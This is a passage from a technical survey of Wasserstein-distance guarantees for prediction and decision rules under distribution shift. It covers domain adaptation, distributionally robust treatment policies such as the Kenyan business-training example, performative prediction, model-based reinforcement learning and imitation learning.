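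Shen and colleagues assume that f_P and f_Q are the same function. The proof works without this assumption, because J accounts for any disagreement between them. However, the bound covers only predicted probabilities, because a rule that turns them into a yes or a no has a jump and therefore no finite K.

*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives a bound without J. It assumes that a map T moves each input from the source to the target, as when a sensor drifts, and that the label has the same distribution given x at the source as given T(x) at the target. T must also be invertible and move P_X to Q_X with the smallest possible average distance. Applying T to every labelled source example then changes only the input, so the distance between the full distributions of inputs and labels equals W1(P_X, Q_X), which can be estimated from unlabelled data.

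Their method computes W1 between the two samples of inputs, adds a margin for sampling error, and uses the total r as the radius for distributionally robust training. If the losses have Lipschitz constant at most L, then with high probability

regret under Q ≤ 2L·r + a term of order 1/√n.

This compares the rule with the best rule for the target, so it is a stronger kind of statement than a bound that starts from the source error. But r includes the sampling error of W1, so r can be large for records with many coordinates even if the source and target populations are the same.

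### The same inputs with reversed labels

Suppose half of the patients at each site have an appointment and half walk in, and the records contain nothing else about them. At the first site, walk-in patients wait more than 30 minutes and patients with appointments do not. The second site sees walk-in patients first, so there it is the other way round. The inputs have the same distribution at both sites, so W1(P_X, Q_X) = 0, but a rule that is always right at the first site is always wrong at the second.

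The bound still holds because J = 1. A rule's errors at the two sites add up to 1 for each type of patient, whatever probability it predicts. The source error and the distance are both zero, so J accounts for the whole target error. More unlabelled records would not help the clinic, because they would look the same if the second site worked like the first.

The example violates Lee and Raginsky's condition. Since the inputs have the same distribution at both sites, the optimal transport map leaves every patient in place, and the condition then requires the labels to be the same at both sites. A map that swaps the two types of patient would match the labels correctly, but it is not optimal. The condition is plausible for a drifting sensor but can easily be false for a clinic with a different queueing policy, and we can't tell whether it holds from the inputs alone.

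Zhou, Shui and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replace J with the average of |f_P − f_Q| over the source inputs. They point out that measuring this term requires target labels, so their method requests labels for the target examples that the classifier is least certain about and that look least like the source data.

Labels chosen in this way may be good for retraining a rule, but they are a poor test of it, because hard cases make its error look larger than it is. A random sample is better for testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 random patients are enough to estimate the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions to within 0.14 with 95% probability. With reversed labels, even ten random patients would be enough to show that the rule is usually wrong, because a rule that is wrong at most half of the time has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting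 all ten wrong.

### Training the features to match

Many methods are designed to reduce the distance between the sites as well as measure it. Shen and colleagues use three neural networks. The first turns inputs into features, and the second predicts labels from the features. The third, called the critic, is trained to keep its slope about 1 while making its average outputs on the source and target features differ as much as possible. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, this difference estimates W1. Training adjusts the first network to lower both the prediction loss on the source and the estimated distance.

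Shen and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, training a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews in one product category and applying it to another. Over twelve pairs of categories, average accuracy rose from 77.8% without adaptation to 82.4% with it. Three other alignment methods reached between 80.7% and 82.2%. For each method, they report the best result from a search over settings, but choosing settings is much harder without target labels. Positive and negative reviews were also equally common in every category, which matters a lot for alignment.

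Suppose that at both sites walk-in patients wait more than 30 minutes and other patients don't, but walk-ins make up half of the patients at the first site and 90% at the second. The rule learned at the first site is then always right at the second, without any adaptation. Now suppose training makes the distributions of features at the two sites identical while the error at the first site stays at zero. Half of the predictions at the first site are "long wait", so half of those at the second must be too. But 90% of patients at the second site have a long wait, so at least 40% of the predictions there are wrong.

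Le, Do and colleagues (2021), in *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance*, prove a general version of this. They define label shift as the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of true label probabilities in the two populations, and show that

label shift ≤ source error + target error + distance between the features.

If the label shift is large, pushing the source error and the feature distance towards zero forces the target error up. In the earlier bound, alignment reduces W1 but can increase J, which now depends on how well a classifier can perform with the new features. W1 can also fall just because the features shrink, which raises K by the same factor.

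So a small W1 after alignment is weak evidence that a rule will work. Alignment is useful when some rule based on the aligned features is accurate in both populations, and checking this requires target labels. With a small random sample of those labels, the clinic can at least check whether the aligned rule does better than the original.

### Choosing whom to treat

A rule that assigns treatments affects outcomes as well as predicting them. In Adjaho and Christensen's model, a person with characteristics X would have the outcome Y₁ with treatment and Y₀ without it, and the treatment effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Let t(X) be 1 if the rule treats the person and 0 if it does not. The welfare of the rule is the average outcome it leads to:

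welfare of t under P = E_P[t(X)·Y₁ + (1 − t(X))·Y₀].

Adjaho and Christensen look for the rule with the highest worst-case welfare over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the experimental population P. Their ground metric adds up the changes in both outcomes and in the characteristics:

d = |y₀ − y₀′| + |y₁ − y₁′| + (distance between x and x′).

With this metric, the radius ε equals the largest possible change in the average treatment effect within the ball, provided that outcomes have room to move that far. The average changes by at most ε because the treatment effect y₁ − y₀ has Lipschitz constant 1. Lowering everybody's Y₁ by ε reaches this bound, since it moves the distribution and lowers the average effect by exactly ε. The radius is therefore much easier to discuss with a policymaker than an abstract distance.

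### When only outcomes shift

Suppose first that people's characteristics stay the same, which the metric can express by making any change in x infinitely costly. Welfare counts one outcome per person, so it can fall by at most ε. An imaginary opponent achieves this by lowering Y₁ by ε for everybody the rule treats and Y₀ by ε for everybody else. So for every rule,

worst-case welfare = welfare under P − ε.

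Every rule loses the same amount, so the rule with the highest ordinary welfare also has the highest worst-case welfare. Adjaho and Christensen show that this rule stays optimal in the worst case when outcomes have a lower limit. They also extend the result to target populations whose characteristics have a different but known distribution, as long as the analyst reweights the data to match that distribution.

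This is a good argument for ordinary policy learning, but the rule may not be the best one for the actual target. If a treatment helps everybody in the experiment and harms everybody in the target, the best rule for the target is to treat nobody. The earlier bound limits the regret to at most ε, because the outcomes of two rules for the same person differ by the treatment effect or not at all, which gives M = 1.

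### People near the treatment boundary

Welfare can change far more when characteristics also shift, because a small change in x can move a person across the boundary between treatment and no treatment. Welfare jumps there, so L·W1 gives no bound. Adjaho and Christensen use the dual of robust optimisation instead and find that the worst-case welfare is the largest value, over all λ ≥ 1, of

E_P[min(Y₀ + λ·h₀(X), Y₁ + λ·h₁(X))] − λ·ε.

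Here h₀(x) is the distance from x to the nearest characteristics that the rule leaves untreated, and h₁(x) is the distance to the nearest ones that it treats. As before, λ is the opponent's penalty per unit of distance.

For a treated person, h₁ is zero, so the minimum is either Y₁ or Y₀ + λ·h₀. The opponent moves the person out of treatment if the lost benefit, Y₁ − Y₀, is greater than the penalty for the move, λ·h₀. Similarly, the opponent moves an untreated person into treatment if treatment would harm them by more than λ·h₁. λ is never below 1, because lowering outcomes directly always uses one unit of distance per unit of welfare, and if λ were smaller, the opponent would lower outcomes without limit.

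Suppose that everybody's untreated outcome is 0, and that the rule treats the half of the people who would gain 10 from treatment and leaves out the half who would lose 10. Ordinary welfare is 5. If everybody is 2 units from the boundary, moving a person across it lowers their outcome by 10, or 5 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.5, the opponent moves a quarter of the people across, and welfare falls to 2.5. If everybody were at least 10 units away, moving people across would do no more harm per unit of distance than lowering their outcomes directly, and welfare would fall only to 4.5.

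The rule is more fragile when people with the same characteristics respond differently to treatment. If half of the people in the treated half gain 30 and the others lose 10, with everybody still 2 units from the boundary, the average effect in that half is still 10 and ordinary welfare is still 5. But the opponent now moves only people who gain 30, so worst-case welfare falls to −2.5. Treating everybody gives an ordinary welfare of 0, but its worst case is only −0.5 because there is no boundary to cross. A rule that looks clearly better in the experiment can therefore have a much worse guarantee than treating everybody.

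These numbers depend on how distance towards the boundary is converted into units of outcome. When characteristics and outcomes have different units, Adjaho and Christensen recommend rescaling the characteristics to the spread of the untreated outcomes. This convention is sensible, but it does not measure how likely people are to cross the boundary.

### Business training in Kenya

Adjaho and Christensen apply the method to an experiment by McKenzie and Puerto, who offered business training to rural Kenyan firms run by women. Of the 2,009 firms in the data, 1,096 were in the training group. After a year, training had raised profits by an average of 157 shillings, about 11% of the average without it. Adjaho and Christensen consider rules that assign training to firms whose earlier profits fall within some interval. The interval with the highest ordinary welfare runs from 40 to 3,034 shillings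 and includes 98% of firms.

To choose ε, Adjaho and Christensen look at how much profits drift without training. Average profits of untrained firms were 1,467 shillings after one year and 1,493 after three, a rise of 13 a year. For a policymaker who acts four years after the experiment, this suggests an ε of about 50, just under a third of the training effect. However, a change in the average is only a lower bound on W1, because gains and losses at different firms cancel out, so 50 may well be too small.

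The worst-case formula also requires the joint distribution of trained and untrained profits. The experiment identifies only the distribution of each, because no firm is observed both with and without training. Suppose that untrained profits are 10 or 20 and trained profits are 15 or 25, each with probability 1/2. If firms keep their rank, training raises every firm's profits by 5. If the ranks reverse, half of the firms gain 15 and half lose 5. The average effect is 5 in both cases, but the second gives the opponent more variation in effects to exploit.

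Adjaho and Christensen therefore calculate two limits. Among firms with the same characteristics, keeping the ranks gives the highest possible worst-case welfare, and reversing them gives the lowest. In the Kenyan data, the standard deviation of the estimated individual effects is 707 shillings with the same ranks and 3,225 with reversed ranks. With the same ranks, the rules with the highest worst-case welfare are:

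| ε in shillings | Firms to train |
|---|---|
| 0 | Earlier profits between 40 and 3,034 |
| 0.1 | Earlier profits below 3,299 |
| 0.5 | Earlier profits below 3,246 |
| 1 or more | All firms |

With reversed ranks, training all firms is already the best choice at ε = 0.5, so the choice of rule hardly depends on whether ε should be 50 or more.

At ε = 25, the worst-case welfare of the ordinary rule is more than 100 shillings below its welfare in the experiment, even if firms keep their ranks. Many firms with large gains have profits just below the upper limit of 3,034, so a small increase in profit can take them out of the programme. The worst-case welfare of training everybody is only 25 shillings lower than in the experiment. At ε = 50, training everybody still guarantees an average gain of 157 − 50 = 107 shillings, however the ranks are related. The ordinary rule remains better than no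 training up to an ε of about 70 if firms keep their ranks.

The worst case is rather contrived, though, because it requires profits to rise past the limit mainly at the firms that would gain most from training, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary growth to follow that pattern. Adjaho and Christensen offer a variant in which the opponent can only use the average effect among firms with the same characteristics. This variant also avoids the problem with ranks, because an experiment can identify those averages. A simpler argument for training everybody is that the ordinary rule leaves out only 2% of firms, so including them costs little.

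### A separate limit for each group

Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, also protects treatment rules against shifts in outcomes, but lets the outcome distribution at each value x of the characteristics move separately, by a Wasserstein distance of up to δ. The worst-case average outcome of a treatment at x is its average in the source population minus δ, or the lowest possible outcome if that is higher. If average outcomes can always fall by the full δ, every rule loses δ, and the ordinary rule is again optimal in the worst case.

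A lower limit on outcomes can change this. In Kido's example, outcomes cannot fall below 0, δ is 1, and the policymaker can choose only between two rules:

| Average outcome | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in the source | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Women, in the source | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Men, in the worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Women, in the worst case | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If 60% of the target population are men, rule A has the higher ordinary welfare, 0.86 against 0.84. In the worst case, rule B has the higher welfare, 0.20 against 0.16, because men's outcomes fall to 0 under both rules and only women's outcomes still differ. With Adjaho and Christensen's single ball, the opponent could lower women's outcomes with any distance left over after men's outcomes reached 0, so rule A would never do worse than rule B.

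If the distribution of characteristics in the target is unknown, Kido lets it vary within a limit on a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler. This changes how common each group is but does not move anybody across the treatment boundary. Differences in individual effects within a group then don't affect the criterion, so an experiment can identify all of it. However, the target cannot contain characteristics that never occur in the source. Kido's approach seems better when the same groups exist in both places in different proportions, and Adjaho and Christensen's when characteristics such as profits drift over time.

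Kido tested the method on employment programmes for single parents on welfare, using an experiment in San Diego to choose a rule for Arkansas. Kido then used an experiment in Arkansas to estimate how well each rule would have done there. For all ten positive values of δ that Kido tried, estimated earnings were at least as high as with the ordinary rule, and at δ = 9 the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because trying ten values makes a significant result more likely. A government without the Arkansas outcomes would also not have known to choose δ = 9.

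In all of these studies, a person's or firm's outcome is a single number. *Wasserstein Policy Learning for Distributional Outcomes* (2026) concerns treatment rules for outcomes that are themselves distributions. An example would be the distribution of a firm's daily profits over a year. Kido uses W1 to limit how far the target can be from the source, but W1 can also serve as the ground metric between firms' outcomes. With that metric, a utility equal to a firm's average daily profit has L = 1, and a utility equal to its average on the worst quarter of days has L = 4. The basic bound then applies to whole populations of firms. It does not cover a utility that counts a firm's loss-making days, because that utility still jumps at zero profit.

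## Decisions repeated over time

A clinic that uses the same rule every day affects its own future data. Short waits may attract more patients, and a backlog today lengthens tomorrow's waits. Each further step multiplies the W1 distance by some constant, so a small shift can grow. The guarantees for repeated decisions depend mainly on the size of that constant.

### Rules that change their own data

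Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data they are about. The field began with a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with two examples. A navigation app may recommend a side road after a concert, and so many drivers then take it that it becomes the slower route. Loan applicants may rearrange their finances to suit a bank's credit model.

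Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data once people respond to a rule with parameters θ. The response is ε-sensitive if

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

So ε is a Lipschitz constant for the response of a whole population. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of people who face a linear classifier with weights θ and change their features from x to x − εθ. If we pair each person's features under θ with their features under θ′, every pair is ε·‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so the response is ε-sensitive.

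The usual response to such a shift is to retrain the rule on the new data, which changes the data again. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule.

### Why retraining converges

Let G(θ) be the parameters with the lowest expected loss under D(θ), so that retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters has Lipschitz constant β in the data, and the loss has curvature at least c in the parameters, which can take any value. As in the earlier regret bound for smooth problems, the best parameters under two distributions are then at most β/c times their W1 distance apart, because the gradient at a distance r from the minimum has size at least c·r. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε·‖θ − θ′‖, so

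‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (ε·β/c)·‖θ − θ′‖.

If ρ = ε·β/c is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most ρ. There is then exactly one stable rule, and after t rounds the distance to it is at most ρ^t times the initial distance. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) uses separate constants for how fast the gradient changes with the data and with the parameters. Only the constant for the data appears in ρ.

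Suppose the clinic announces an expected wait of θ minutes, and staff hurry less when patients expect a longer wait, so the mean wait becomes μ + εθ while the spread stays the same. The clinic chooses θ to minimise ½(z − θ)², where z is the actual wait. The gradient is θ − z, so β = c = 1 and ρ = ε. Retraining sets each announcement to the mean wait that followed the previous one. With μ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the announcements go from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 minutes, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 20. With ε = 1.2, they go from 10 to 22, then 36.4, and grow without limit, so we can't drop the condition ρ < 1.

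Patients may also respond in the opposite way, staying at home when the clinic announces a long wait. If the mean wait is 10 − 0.5·θ, the announcements go from 10 to 5, 7.5 and 6.25, alternating above and below 6.67 as they approach it. The sensitivity is again 0.5.

With a finite sample, each round also adds an error. If this error moves the fitted parameters by at most e, a distance r from the stable rule becomes at most ρ·r + e after one round. In the long run, the distance is at most e/(1 − ρ), which is ten times e when ρ is 0.9. Farina and Perdomo note that the 2020 paper's guarantees for finite samples worsen exponentially with the dimension.

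Wang and colleagues combine retraining with distributionally robust training, fitting each new rule against the worst distribution near the latest sample. They prove that retraining still converges under similar conditions. They also let the level of robustness depend on the rule. This reduces the curvature that convergence relies on, so the level must not change too abruptly from one rule to the next.

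### A stable rule need not be the best one

Retraining treats the data as fixed, so it ignores the rule's effect on them. Suppose the clinic also wants shorter waits and has the loss ½(z − θ)² + z. For a given z, the extra term does not depend on θ, so retraining with μ = 10 and ε = 0.5 still leads to an announcement of 20 minutes and a mean wait of 20. The best announcement is 18 minutes, which would lead to a mean wait of 19. The forecast would then be wrong by 1 minute on average, which adds 0.5 to the expected loss, but the shorter wait reduces it by 1.

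The difference is small if the response is weak. Let s be the stable rule, o the rule with the lowest loss on the data it produces itself, and r the distance between them. On the data that s produces, s has a lower expected loss than o by at least c·r²/2. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the data, switching to the data that o produces lowers the loss of o by at most L·ε·r. The overall advantage of o is therefore at most

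L·ε·r − c·r²/2 ≤ L²·ε²/(2c).

Halving the sensitivity divides this bound by four. When responses are strong, the bound is too large to be useful, and Farina and Perdomo cite cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss.

### When the response jumps

Many institutions act on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo report that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. If few students are near the cutoff, the population may still respond gradually to changes in the rule. If many have nearly the same prediction, a tiny change in the rule can change the data a lot, and no finite ε exists.

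Retraining can then cycle forever. In an example from the 2020 paper, the loss is (z − θ)², where θ is the prediction and the outcome z is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Here no prediction is stable. A prediction of 0 produces the outcome 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. That produces the outcome 0, so retraining changes the prediction back to 0.

Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of rules can be stable. The institution picks a rule at random from a list each time it makes a prediction. The mixture is stable if no single rule has a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces. Any online learning algorithm whose cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds leads to a stable mixture. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight.

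The proof needs no assumption about how people respond. In round t, the algorithm uses the rule θ_t and observes an outcome z_t from D(θ_t). The regret guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those that depend on the algorithm's choices. So for any fixed rule θ′, the average of ℓ(z_t, θ_t) − ℓ(z_t, θ′) over N rounds is at most the regret divided by N. The expected value of this average is exactly how much θ′ could improve on an equal mixture of θ_1, …, θ_N.

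A simple algorithm of this kind is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the example, starting from 0, the predictions are then 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which settle down near ½. For losses with curvature at least c and gradients of size at most g, the mixture is within

(g²/2c)·(1 + ln N)/N

of stability, on average over the samples. In the example g = 2 and c = 2, so the bound is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. Losses that are convex but have no minimum curvature give a slower rate, of order 1/√N.

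The result also covers several institutions that affect each other's data. The earlier condition required the sum of the squares of their ρ values to be below 1, so sixteen clinics with ρ = 0.25 each would fail it. With mixtures, each institution only needs to use an algorithm with low regret.

Mixtures have a practical drawback, since two identical students may get different predictions. But a single stable rule may not exist, or may be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding one is PPAD-complete when ρ is above 1, even if the response is Lipschitz. PPAD is a class of problems, many of them about finding fixed points, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A stable mixture can also be far from the best available, because stability doesn't account for the rule's effect on the data.

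### Planning with a learned model

In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For a clinic, the state might be the backlog and the action the number of staff on duty. Each state gives a reward, and a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γ^n, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

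Suppose the clinic has learned a model of how the backlog develops and uses it to estimate the value of a policy. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) bound the error of this estimate in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that from every state, the model's distribution of the next state is within Δ of the true one in W1. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the W1 distance between two distributions of states. If K differs between the model and reality, the bound uses the smaller value.

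Start reality and the model in the same state, and let e_n be the W1 distance between their state distributions after n steps. One more step through the same dynamics multiplies this distance by at most K, and using the model instead of reality for that step adds at most Δ. By the triangle inequality, e_{n+1} ≤ K·e_n + Δ, so

e_n ≤ Δ·(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)).

If the reward has Lipschitz constant K_R, the expected rewards at step n differ by at most K_R·e_n. Multiplying by γ^n and adding up over all steps gives

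value error ≤ γ·K_R·Δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), provided that γK < 1.

For γ = 0.9, Δ = 0.01 and K_R = 1, the bound is very sensitive to K:

| K | Bound on the value error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 9 |
| 1.12 | none |

A linear example attains the bound, so no general improvement is possible. If the true dynamics multiply the state by K at each step, the model does the same but also adds Δ, and the reward is K_R times the state, then the value error from state 0 exactly equals the bound.

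K is often above 1. Asadi and colleagues describe a robot on a grid with obstacles, where moves from two neighbouring squares can end two squares apart because a wall blocks one of the moves. K is 2 for this grid, so the bound exists only if γ is below ½.

If rewards vary by at most 1, the error in the expected reward at any step is at most 1, however far apart the states are, so some guarantee remains for larger K. With K = 1.2, the bound on e_n passes 1 at step 17, when discounting has reduced the weight of a reward to 0.17. Capping the bound at 1 from then on limits the total error to 2.9, compared with 9 without any information about the model.

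The metric matters as much in repeated decisions as in a single one. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random processes with ten states, each with an inaccurate model. When the reward was the state's number, so that nearby states had similar rewards, model error measured in W1 predicted the value error better than model error measured in total variation or Kullback–Leibler divergence. W1 had no advantage when the rewards were random.

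### Choosing a policy in the model

The best policy in the model may react abruptly to the state, but the bound on the best value requires the constant K to hold only for each fixed action. Applying the same sequence of actions from two starting states at distance d keeps their state distributions within K^n·d of each other after n steps. The best achievable value therefore has Lipschitz constant at most K_R/(1 − γK).

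*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) compares the optimal values of the real system and the model. If the rewards are known and one of the two has an optimal value function V with Lipschitz constant L_V, replacing the dynamics for one step changes the value by at most γ·L_V·Δ. Any difference after that step is multiplied by γ, so the total difference is at most γ·L_V·Δ/(1 − γ), the same formula as in Asadi and colleagues.

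The same argument bounds the gap between the value the model predicts for its own best policy and the value that policy actually achieves. Adding the two bounds shows that the regret is at most 2γ·L_V·Δ/(1 − γ), much as in a single decision. With K = 1 and the numbers above, the regret is at most 1.8.

Zhou and colleagues also give a version that replaces L_V·Δ with a smaller quantity, the model's largest error in the expected value of V at the next state. They find this version better suited to statistical analysis because only the average of V has to be right. The factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears when rewards are averaged over a long time instead of discounted. If K = 0.5, K_R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, and the states lie in a bounded region, the best long-run average reward changes by at most 0.02 per step.

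### Simulators that planners can exploit

Requiring an error of at most Δ in every state is a lot to ask of a learned model. Data usually show only that the model is accurate on average, while a planner may choose a policy precisely because the model is wrong about the states it visits. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove that for every policy,

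value error ≤ γ·L_v·κ·(average W1 error on the data).

L_v is a Lipschitz constant for expected values in the simulator. The coverage constant κ compares how often policies visit each combination of state and action with how often it occurs in the data. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data. The discounted number of steps is 10, so 5 of them fall in this situation, and κ is at least 5/0.001 = 5,000. If the simulator is off by 1 there and exact everywhere else, its average error over the data is only 0.001, but with κ = 5,000 the bound is 4.5·L_v.

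To find situations where the simulator has large errors, Dann and colleagues train a second policy in the real environment, with the simulator's local W1 error as its reward. The highest value this policy can reach, multiplied by γ·L_v, bounds the value error of every ordinary policy. The theorem gives only an upper bound, although they call the relation a duality. A policy can collect large errors that cancel out or don't affect the reward.

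In one test, on five simulated control tasks, the initial training data contained few examples of contacts, joint limits and other abrupt changes. Collecting data where the error was high reduced the prediction error in these regions by a factor of between 1.55 and 2.2. The comparison model had only the original data, so the improvement partly reflects better data. In another test, on four tasks, both methods could collect a million steps in the real environment. Policies trained entirely in the new simulators came close to the best real performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the comparison simulators failed on three.

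A small average error is not enough to justify a particular decision, though. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small model error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions. It recommends a new policy only if the policy's predicted advantage over the current one exceeds the sum of the error bounds for both. The paper's bounds use total variation distance, but the same test works with the W1 bounds if values are Lipschitz.

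Zhu and colleagues also prove that observing a policy fail is not always enough to tell whether the model or the planning method caused the failure. The answer depends on what the same planner would have done with a perfect model, which may involve untried actions. They construct environments that produce the same data under the policy, even though the model accounts for all of the loss in one and none in another. Trying the other actions helps distinguish these cases, but collecting more data from the same policy does not.

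Always following the world model lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate from 63% to 51% on three benchmarks in which language models have to call software tools. Following it only when the predicted advantage was large enough, as the rule prescribes, raised the rate to 92%.

### Copying an expert

A system can learn to copy an expert's actions instead of planning. Small differences between its policy and the expert's can lead to different states, where further differences follow. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) bounds the resulting loss in value.

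Let q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the imitator from then on. If q has Lipschitz constant L_q, then

expert's value − imitator's value ≤ L_q/(1 − γ)·(average W1 distance between their actions).

The average is over the states the expert visits, with more weight on earlier visits. To prove the result, let the expert act for n steps before the imitator takes over. Increasing n by one changes a single action from the imitator's to the expert's, and the basic bound limits the effect on q. Summing these effects over all n completes the proof.

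The average W1 distance is at most the square root of the mean squared error, which many imitation methods minimise. Total variation distance would give no useful guarantee here, because it is 1 whenever two deterministic actions differ, however slightly.

The difficulty is L_q. Let L_p be the Lipschitz constant of the next state's distribution as a function of the state and the action, L_r that of the reward, and L_π that of the imitator's policy. Then L_q is at most

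L_r/(1 − γ·L_p·(1 + L_π)),

provided that γ·L_p·(1 + L_π) < 1. The factor 1 + L_π is there because a change in the state also changes the action. With γ = 0.99 and L_π = 1, L_p would have to be below 0.505, so two states would have to move to about half their distance apart under the same action. Maran and colleagues call this condition "very demanding and often unrealistic".

A value function can fail to be Lipschitz even when the environment and the policy both are. In one example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, the reward equals the state, and there is only one action. Each step multiplies the state by 1.15 and cuts the result off at −1 or 1. For γ = 0.9, the value function is not Lipschitz, because the discounted reward at step n has slope (0.9·1.15)^n = 1.035^n near 0, and the sum of these slopes is infinite. The value is 0 at 0, about 0.91 at 0.01, and about 0.034 at 0.0001,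 so the ratio of the value to the distance from 0 grows from about 91 to about 340 as the state gets closer to 0.

Maran and colleagues adapt the example to prove that no bound proportional to the average W1 distance holds for all Lipschitz environments and policies. So even when every step is smooth, the utility of the whole sequence may not be Lipschitz.

### The guarantee that survives

The value function in this example is still continuous, because two states can't move further apart than the width of the state space. Let D be that width, and K the factor by which distances can grow at each step. After n steps, two states that started at distance d are at most min(K^n·d, D) apart. For any α between 0 and 1, this is at most (K^n·d)^α·D^(1−α). Multiplying by L_r·γ^n and adding up gives

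difference in value ≤ L_r·D^(1−α)·d^α/(1 − γ·K^α),

which is finite as long as γ·K^α < 1, or α < ln(1/γ)/ln K. Functions that satisfy such a bound, with a power of the distance in place of the distance itself, are called Hölder continuous. For a policy that reacts to the state, K is L_p·(1 + L_π).

In the example, α can be anything below 0.75. For the states 0 and 0.01, the bound is smallest at about α = 0.57, where it is 3.8. The true difference is 0.91.

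For imitation, the loss is at most a constant times the average W1 distance raised to the power α. When α is close to 0.75, making this bound ten times smaller requires making the average W1 distance more than twenty times smaller. Maran and colleagues prove that no exponent above ln(1/γ)/ln K is possible in general. An imitation method can minimise the average W1 distance without knowing α.

Adding random noise to the actions restores a linear bound, for the same reason that a random discount helped the seller. Averaging a bounded function over noise removes its jumps. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and no value exceeds q_max in size, the loss is at most

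q_max/(σ·(1 − γ))·(average W1 distance between the actions before the noise).

The environment does not have to be smooth. With γ = 0.9, q_max = 10 and an average distance of 0.01, the bound is 1 for σ = 1 and 10 for σ = 0.1. However, the bound compares a noisy imitator with a noisy expert, who may do worse than the original. Maran and colleagues tested nine combinations of a control task and a trained expert. In at least seven, performance did not drop much even when the noise was close to half the width of the range of possible actions.

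### When information arrives before the decision

The planning bounds so far compare the next state in reality with the next state in the model, starting from the same current state. Measuring W1 between distributions of whole sequences, with each sequence treated as one outcome, fails if people can act on information as it arrives.

Suppose a signal of δ or −δ appears first, each with probability ½, followed by an outcome of 1 or −1 with the same sign. After seeing the signal, someone bets on the sign of the outcome, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The bet is worth 1 because the signal always has the same sign as the outcome. If the signal is always 0 instead and the distribution of the outcome is unchanged, the bet is worth 0.

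If the distance between two sequences is the sum of the differences at each step, the two distributions are δ apart in W1, because the best coupling matches equal outcomes and moves each signal by δ. So the value of the bet can fall by 1 after an arbitrarily small shift, even though the payoff of each fixed bet is Lipschitz in the outcome with L = 1.

The basic bound still holds, but it doesn't apply to the policy "bet on the sign of the signal". Combined with the payoff, this policy gives a utility that jumps when the signal crosses 0 and so has no finite L. A policy with Lipschitz constant L_π has to vary the size of its bet gradually with the signal, and it can earn at most L_π·δ in the first case. The W1 guarantee would hold for such policies, but they can't make good use of a small signal.

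The coupling also uses information that nobody has at the time, because it pairs a signal of 0 with δ or −δ according to the later outcome. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that ignore time even more, comparing the states two policies visit as a "bag of states", without regard to their order.

### The nested distance

The nested distance between two random sequences X and Y is the smallest expected distance between them over all couplings that do not use future information. In such a coupling, once X is known up to any time t, also knowing Y up to time t does not help predict the future of X, and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler developed the nested distance for multistage planning, and other authors call it the adapted Wasserstein distance.

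For sequences of two steps, it is

min over couplings of X₁ and Y₁ of E[d(X₁, Y₁) + W1(P(·|X₁), Q(·|Y₁))],

where P(·|X₁) is the distribution of the second outcome given the first. One W1 problem sits inside another. For longer sequences, we repeat this calculation backwards from the last step.

In the betting example, the signals are δ apart. Given the signal, the outcome is certain in the first case and a fair coin toss in the second. Half of the probability must move a distance of 2, from one sign to the other, so the inner W1 distance is 1. The nested distance is therefore 1 + δ, which is enough to account for the whole fall in value.

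The stability theorem has the same form as the basic bound. Suppose that actions do not affect the sequence of outcomes, and that utility has Lipschitz constant L in the outcome sequence for every fixed series of actions. Then the highest expected utility a policy can achieve under P differs from the highest under Q by at most L times the nested distance between P and Q.

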